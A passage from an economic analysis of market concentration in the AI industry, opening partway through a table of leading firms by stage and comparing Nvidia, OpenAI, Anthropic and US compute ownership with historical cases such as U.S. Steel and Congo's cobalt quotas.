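| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, about 60% | At least 4 | CUDA and reserved factory capacity |
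| Owning AI compute | Google, about 25% | None | Its own chips and profits from advertising |
| Using AI compute | OpenAI, 10–15% | None | Revenue and investors' money |

The view that majorities last fits the manufacturing stages best. Like rare-earth refining, they need equipment and practical knowledge that rivals can't buy quickly. Nvidia is a less certain case. It has kept its majority while charging very high prices, but only for a few years, and U.S. Steel also looked secure after holding a majority for that long. Nvidia's largest customers can also design their own chips, which very few of IBM's customers could do.

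The market for AI models fits the view that majority shares shrink over time. Prices are falling fast, and OpenAI, which led in revenue at the start of the year, was second by August. But it lost its lead to a company that was growing even faster, not to small sellers.

OpenAI and Anthropic are together gaining relative to the rest of the industry, even as the lead passes between them. The two could end up controlling most AI compute, with neither holding a majority. That outcome would be closer to Sutton's prediction of a few large firms than to either erosion or monopoly.

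Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, so the United States already has a majority if one counts by the owners' nationality, although no single American company does. For now the five compete with one another, and all of them except Meta rent out chips, including to foreign customers. The US government could turn their separate shares into something closer to a national monopoly by deciding who may use their chips, as Congo's government did with cobalt by setting quotas for its mines.
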